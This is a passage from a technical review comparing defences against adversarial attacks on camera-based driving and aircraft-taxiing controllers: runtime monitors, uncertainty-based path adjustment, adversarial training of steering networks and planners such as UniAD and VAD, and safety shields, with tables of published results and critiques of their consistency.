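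They tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft whose fallback was to brake using only its speed sensor. The plans tolerate camera errors of up to 1.3 metres in position and 7° in heading, and the monitor has to catch anything larger. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, which rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly. Sinha and colleagues used 100 practice runs to set the alarm so that the chance of missing a failure is at most

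δ + 1/(n + 1) + s

where δ is the chosen risk, n is the number of practice runs that contained a failure, and s measures how much failures in use differ from those in practice. If s is zero, a total risk of 5% requires at least 20 practice failures.

In 900 test runs with changing weather, the monitor stayed within its limit on missed failures. With a total risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended off the runway.

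Bad weather is easier to detect than a gradient-sign attack, which leaves the image looking almost normal. An attacker who knows the monitor could also search for a perturbation that shifts the position estimate without triggering the alarm. The term s could then approach 1, which would make the guarantee worthless.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied what a monitor should detect. They used reachability analysis to find the starting positions from which a camera-guided aircraft would leave the runway, then trained a detector on images from those positions. Prediction error was a poor guide to failure, since the aircraft recovered from large errors at some positions but left the runway because of smaller errors at others.

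Each alarm slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second, which reduced the unsafe share of starting states from 25.75% to 14.83%. At 25 images per second, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second would need 20 seconds and 50 metres of continuous alarms to stop. Running the detector also lowered the control rate from 33 to 25 updates per second.

Chakraborty and colleagues adjusted the detector's alarm threshold to miss fewer failures, which raised the share it caught from 98.0% to 99.2% on average across five runways. However, overall accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8% because more safe images set off the alarm.

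They also tried a fallback that replaces the camera's position estimate with a simulated GPS reading and keeps the same steering formula. Unlike braking, this can bring the steering back close to the correct value if the GPS reading is accurate. Like Sinha and colleagues, they tested natural failures, not attacks.

### Adjusting the planned path

The remaining approach changes the car's path as well as its speed when the camera network's output seems uncertain. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), Jiao, Liang and colleagues modified OpenPilot to resist an adversarial patch on the road that looks like dirt. They noticed that the network's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached the patch.

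When confidence falls below a threshold, their system runs the network 20 times with a random fifth of the units switched off in selected layers. The spread of the outputs, combined with the network's own estimate of noise in the data, gives a range for each lane line. The planner then relies less on OpenPilot's original path and more on a path between the lane lines, with more weight on the line it is surer of. The system can also reuse the most confident output from the last 0.35 seconds, and it brakes while confidence stays low. (The published pseudocode for the path has the threshold test the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

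In a closed-loop simulator at 20 metres per second, the patch pushed the original OpenPilot sideways by 0.8 to 1.2 metres, enough to leave the lane. The modified system moved 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in the lane. Across 12 combinations of patch position and strength, it deviated 55% to 91% less than the original.

Braking doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the largest deviation still fell by about 67% in a separate test on recorded highway images, where the speed was fixed. Of the methods tested against an attack here, this one has the best evidence of bringing the car back towards its correct path, though Jiao and colleagues measured the car's position, not its steering error.

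It also offers no formal guarantee, because the spread of a network's outputs doesn't bound its error. A deceived network can be wrong with high confidence. The patches targeted the car's path, and an attacker who also kept the confidence score high could prevent the adjustments from switching on.

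## Does hardening the model work better than correcting its output?

Hardening changes the network's weights so that the same perturbation moves the output less, whereas a shield leaves the network unchanged and corrects its commands afterwards. Hardening can therefore reduce errors too small to trigger a shield. But it can also make the network less accurate on ordinary images, and it may not protect against attacks that weren't included in training.

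### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training is the main method of hardening. The training program attacks each image before using it, so the network learns to give the right output for the attacked version. For a driving regressor with squared error, the aim is to find the weights θ that give

min over θ of (1/N) Σ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of (f_θ(xᵢ + δ) − yᵢ)² ]

The inner maximum is the largest squared error that any perturbation δ within ε can cause on image i. The outer minimum is the lowest average of these largest errors that any set of weights can achieve. The program has to recompute the perturbations as the weights change, because a perturbation calculated for the old weights may cause little error with the new ones.

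A linear regressor has an exact solution for the inner maximum. If r is its error on the clean image and g its gradient, the attack can move the output by up to ε‖g‖₁ in either direction, so the worst squared error is

(|r| + ε‖g‖₁)²

Ordinary training reduces only r, while adversarial training also has to reduce ‖g‖₁, the output's total sensitivity to the pixels. These two aims can conflict. Suppose an attack can shift one network's output by up to 0.40 and another's by up to 0.10, and their clean errors are 0.03 and 0.06. Ordinary training favours the first network because its clean error is lower, but adversarial training favours the second because its worst error is 0.16 instead of 0.43.

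For a deep network, training can only estimate the inner maximum by running an attack. FGSM needs the least compute, but gradient masking can cause it to miss much larger errors, which training on FGSM images would leave uncorrected. Such training could even create these weaknesses, because a misleading gradient near the clean image lowers the training loss just as real robustness does. An iterated attack such as PGD can find the errors that FGSM misses.

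### Early results on steering networks

Deng and colleagues retrained their three steering networks on images from each of their five attacks in turn. Training on gradient-sign images gave these results, with clean error on the steering scale from −1 to 1:

| Network | Clean error, before and after | Gradient-sign success, before and after | AdvGAN success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 0.096, 0.089 | 59.2%, 39.3% | 99.5%, 99.9% |
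| NVIDIA design | 0.106, 0.112 | 31.8%, 12.0% | 99.5%, 99.7% |
| VGG16 | 0.091, 0.089 | 16.2%, 5.8% | 98.0%, 99.0% |

Clean accuracy barely changed, and so did the success rate of AdvGAN, which is allowed much larger pixel changes. Deng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training and defensive distillation each help against two of the five attacks, the gradient-sign attack and one that optimises a perturbation for each image. The evidence that adversarial training helps against the second attack is weak, because training on that attack's own images lowered its success from 99.3% to 90.3% on the NVIDIA design but raised it from 95.8% to 100% on VGG16.

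Training on an attack didn't reliably protect against that attack. When Deng and colleagues trained VGG16 on AdvGAN images, AdvGAN's success rate rose to 99.8%, while the gradient-sign attack's fell to 3.1%, the lowest figure in the study.

They also tested two ways of detecting an attack. Feature squeezing smooths the image or reduces its number of colours, and raises an alarm if this changes the steering value by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, it caught nearly all the attacks but flagged 40% of clean images. A threshold of 0.05 cut false alarms to 5% and detection to 78%. At 30 frames per second, even 5% means one or two false alarms every second. The other detector monitored the car's computer for the extra work of calculating a perturbation, so it couldn't catch a universal pattern calculated in advance. Like the detector in *AD²*, neither method supplies the correct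 steering after an alarm.

### Hardening a complete planner

Newer end-to-end planners contain several modules, and an attack can enter through any of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) hardened two such planners, UniAD and VAD, in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. During training, they added perturbations to the camera images and to the signals passing between modules. They calculated all the perturbations to raise the sum of the modules' losses, because perturbations that target each module's own loss could work against each other. The method also adjusts the weight of each module's loss, although in UniAD the reported weights stayed within about 2% of their starting value.

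Their planning metric is the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over the next three seconds, so lower is better. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

| Planner and test | Original | FGSM training | PGD training | Module-wise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, clean | 1.08 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| UniAD, FGSM | 2.18 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.62 |
| UniAD, PGD | 2.43 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
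| UniAD, AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.15 | 2.31 | 1.78 |
| VAD, clean | 0.73 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| VAD, FGSM | 0.96 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| VAD, PGD | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| VAD, AutoAttack | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

After single-step FGSM training, UniAD's error under FGSM was no higher than on clean images, but PGD, an iterated attack, raised it to 1.99 metres. Ordinary PGD training did no better, so using an iterated attack in training isn't enough by itself. Module-wise training gave the lowest errors under PGD and AutoAttack, but FGSM training was still better against FGSM.

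Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. For UniAD, module-wise training adds 0.20 metres of error on clean images and removes 0.77 metres under AutoAttack, so it lowers the average error only if more than 0.20/(0.20 + 0.77), or 21%, of driving takes place under attack. For VAD under FGSM, it adds 0.35 metres and removes 0.02, so the threshold is 95%. Large errors are more likely to cause crashes, so a designer might harden UniAD even if attacks were much rarer than 21%, but hardening VAD is hard to justify on these figures.

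The VAD figures also look unreliable. The hardened planner did better under FGSM and PGD than on clean images, which is odd because an attacker could have done more damage by leaving the images unchanged. This may be because the attacks raise the loss summed over all modules, which doesn't necessarily raise the planning error. But perturbations calculated on an unhardened model also gave errors of only 0.72 to 0.73 metres, a third below the clean figure. Such a large accidental improvement is unlikely, so the clean and attacked results may come from different test conditions. The text gives a 0.58-metre improvement for VAD, but the largest improvement over the original in the table is 0.11 metres.

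Zhang and colleagues limit image perturbations to 0.2 in their tests but don't state the pixel scale. They trained with limits of up to 3.2, which would make no sense on a 0–1 scale. If the values refer to standardised pixels, 0.2 is about 12 brightness levels out of 255. UniAD's error under PGD fell from 2.17 metres without image perturbations in training to 1.72 with a training limit of 0.8, but only to 2.03 with a limit of 3.2.

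Zhang and colleagues' iterated attacks took only five steps, so their results may overstate the protection. On GTRS-Aug, one of the unshielded planners in *Off the Rails*, the collision rate under attack rose from 32% with five steps to 61% with fifty. Zhang and colleagues did test attacks designed against their defence, in which the attacker could also alter the signals between modules. When such an attack targeted the planning loss, hardening reduced UniAD's error by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6.0 metres to 2.5. That is still roughly twice the hardened planner's error without an attack.

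The closed-loop test in CARLA used a universal pattern instead of FGSM. The pattern lowered the original UniAD's driving score only from 39.4 to 37.9, and the hardened UniAD scored 38.9 under attack. The original VAD fell from 37.7 to 25.6. The paper's table gives the hardened VAD a score of 35.4, which would recover 81% of the loss, but its text gives 26.9, which would recover about 10%. The paper reports no clean driving score for either hardened planner and no collision rates.

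*Off the Rails* (2026) offers evidence on a milder form of hardening. One of its four planners, GTRS-Aug, was trained partly on altered copies of images. On one recorded drive, its score fell least of the four when attacked with a printed patch, and the paper suggests that this training helped. Across the full set of drives, though, its score fell by 7.4%, more than twice as much as for GTRS-DP or GTRS-Dense. Under the paper's per-pixel attack, it fell by 73%.

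### Crashes without an attacker

A hardened network can drive worse even when nobody attacks it. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict road curvature from a camera image. They used an iterated gradient-sign attack in training, with ε from 0 (ordinary training) to 8, apparently on the 0–255 scale. Each network then steered a simulated car through 400 runs. Half the runs used summer and winter scenes like those in training, and half used autumn and night scenes new to the network. Leaving the road counted as a crash.

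Most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash, but none of the hardened networks could drive safely at the larger training values of ε. A larger convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate, performed better than the small baseline network. Hardening made every design drive worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn.

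These runs measure only the downside of hardening, because the researchers didn't attack the networks while they drove. They measured its benefit on a different task, in which a network recognises which of three hand gestures is shown. The attacked images in the table below come from the validation set and the clean ones from a separate collection, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Weight perturbation extends adversarial training by disturbing the network's weights as well as the image.

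| Network and training | Accuracy under attack at ε = 8 | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50, hardened at ε = 4 | 77.0% | 68.6% |
| ViT-Large, ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large, hardened at ε = 8 with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Lechner and colleagues' gesture results don't support their conclusion that the accuracy lost through adversarial training is an order of magnitude larger than the robustness gained. Hardening lowered ResNet50's clean accuracy by 25 percentage points and raised its accuracy under attack by 75. The hardened ViT-Large improved on both measures, although it remained about five points below the best ordinarily trained network on clean images. Elsewhere they claim more narrowly that recent improvements to adversarial training are small compared with the accuracy lost. The driving results do support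 their advice against using adversarial training yet, since most of the images a car processes are unattacked.

A third experiment built a safety rule into the network. A small robot chose one of seven movements from 541 laser readings, and training guaranteed that it would never choose to move forward towards an obstacle. The best ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, compared with 78.7% for the best one under the loosest version of the rule and about 54% under the strictest. A separate shield could check the same readings and block the same movements without retraining the network. It would change only commands that broke the rule, leaving correct commands in clear space unchanged.

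### Hardening a policy that doesn't use images

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller drawback in a simpler system. Their policies learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. The inputs are the car's speed and heading and the relative distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. The only output is an acceleration. The car must turn left across oncoming traffic in SUMO, a traffic simulator.

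IGCARL trains a second learning program to attack the driving policy and rewards it only when the car crashes. At each moment the attacker chooses a target acceleration, and an iterated gradient-sign attack of 50 steps searches for input changes that make the policy produce it. This lets the attacker plan a series of small errors that lead to a collision later. The driving policy trains against this attacker under two constraints. One keeps the policy's estimated collision risk low on clean inputs, and the other limits the average squared difference between its outputs on attacked and clean inputs. The second constraint comes close to directly requiring accuracy under attack.

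The table gives the share of turns completed without a collision. SAC is an ordinary learning method, SAC_Lag and FNI build safety into the learning, and DARRL is an earlier form of adversarial training.

| ε | SAC | SAC_Lag | FNI | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 90.4% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 16.8% | 50.3% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
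| 0.05 | 6.5% | 4.8% | 7.0% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

The safe methods gave little protection. At an ε of 0.03, FNI completed half its turns and SAC_Lag did worse than ordinary SAC, and at 0.05 both failed almost completely. A policy that has learned to brake when another car is close will still pull out if false inputs make that car seem far away.

IGCARL did best at the two larger values of ε but slightly worse than SAC at 0.01. Without an attack, it kept its perfect success rate and drove only about 4% slower than SAC. IGCARL and DARRL did better at 0.05 than at 0.03. A policy's true worst case can't improve as ε grows, because an attacker allowed 0.05 could use any perturbation allowed at 0.03. Either the learned attacker missed better attacks at 0.05, or Fan and colleagues trained a separate policy for each ε and the one for 0.05 was stronger.

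The drawbacks of hardening were small here but may be larger for policies that use cameras, since this policy has about twenty inputs with clear physical meanings. It also controls only speed, so the results don't cover steering errors.

### Comparing hardening with a shield

Hardening has an advantage for accuracy under attack because it also reduces errors within the safe set, which a shield does not correct. Module-wise training cut the error that PGD added to UniAD's path from 1.35 metres to 0.44 metres.

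A shield with correct limits preserves clean accuracy better than hardening does, because it adds no error. Hardening changes the output on every image, and it raised the clean error of both UniAD and VAD. Deng and colleagues found almost no such increase, but their hardening gave much narrower protection.

The evidence on crashes also favours shields, at least when they have accurate information. ShieldNN prevented nearly all pedestrian collisions in its tests, although those tests involved no attack. Hardening reduced crashes under attack most clearly in Fan and colleagues' left-turn tests, where the collision rate at an ε of 0.05 fell from 93.5% with SAC to 12.8% with IGCARL. But in Lechner and colleagues' driving test, strong hardening caused crashes that ordinary training avoided.

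Hardening depends more than shielding on knowing the attack in advance. The designer has to choose an attack and an ε for training, and UniAD's results worsened when that ε was too small or too large. Module-wise training also made almost no difference to UniAD under two attacks that limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. A shield can correct a wrong command regardless of the cause, if the shield's own limits are reliable.

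None of these studies attacks a hardened network with a shield behind it. IGCARL comes closest, but its safety constraints apply during training, not to commands issued while the car drives. Fan and colleagues also describe driving systems that check each action for safety, and note that such methods typically assume clean inputs.

A rough calculation shows why the combination is worth testing. It uses the earlier example, with a correct steering value of 0.05 and a safe interval from −0.30 to 0.30, and the average shifts that Wu and colleagues measured. It assumes that hardening cuts each shift to a third, roughly as it did for UniAD, and ignores the accuracy that hardening loses on clean images.

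| ε (0–255 scale) | Error with shield only | Error with hardening only | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.497 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.250 | 0.816 | 0.250 |

Hardening helps more than the shield against weak attacks but less against strong ones. The hardened network's extra error on clean inputs would reduce its benefit at small ε, and hardening might not shrink the attack-induced shift in a real network's output by the same factor at every ε.

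Hardening could also help a shield that has to rely on the camera. In the earlier braking example, if hardening cut the distance network's sensitivity by two-thirds, the nearest possible distance at an ε of 4 would rise from 20 metres to 33, and the speed limit from 15.5 to 20 metres per second. The shield would still have to allow for any accuracy the distance network lost through hardening.
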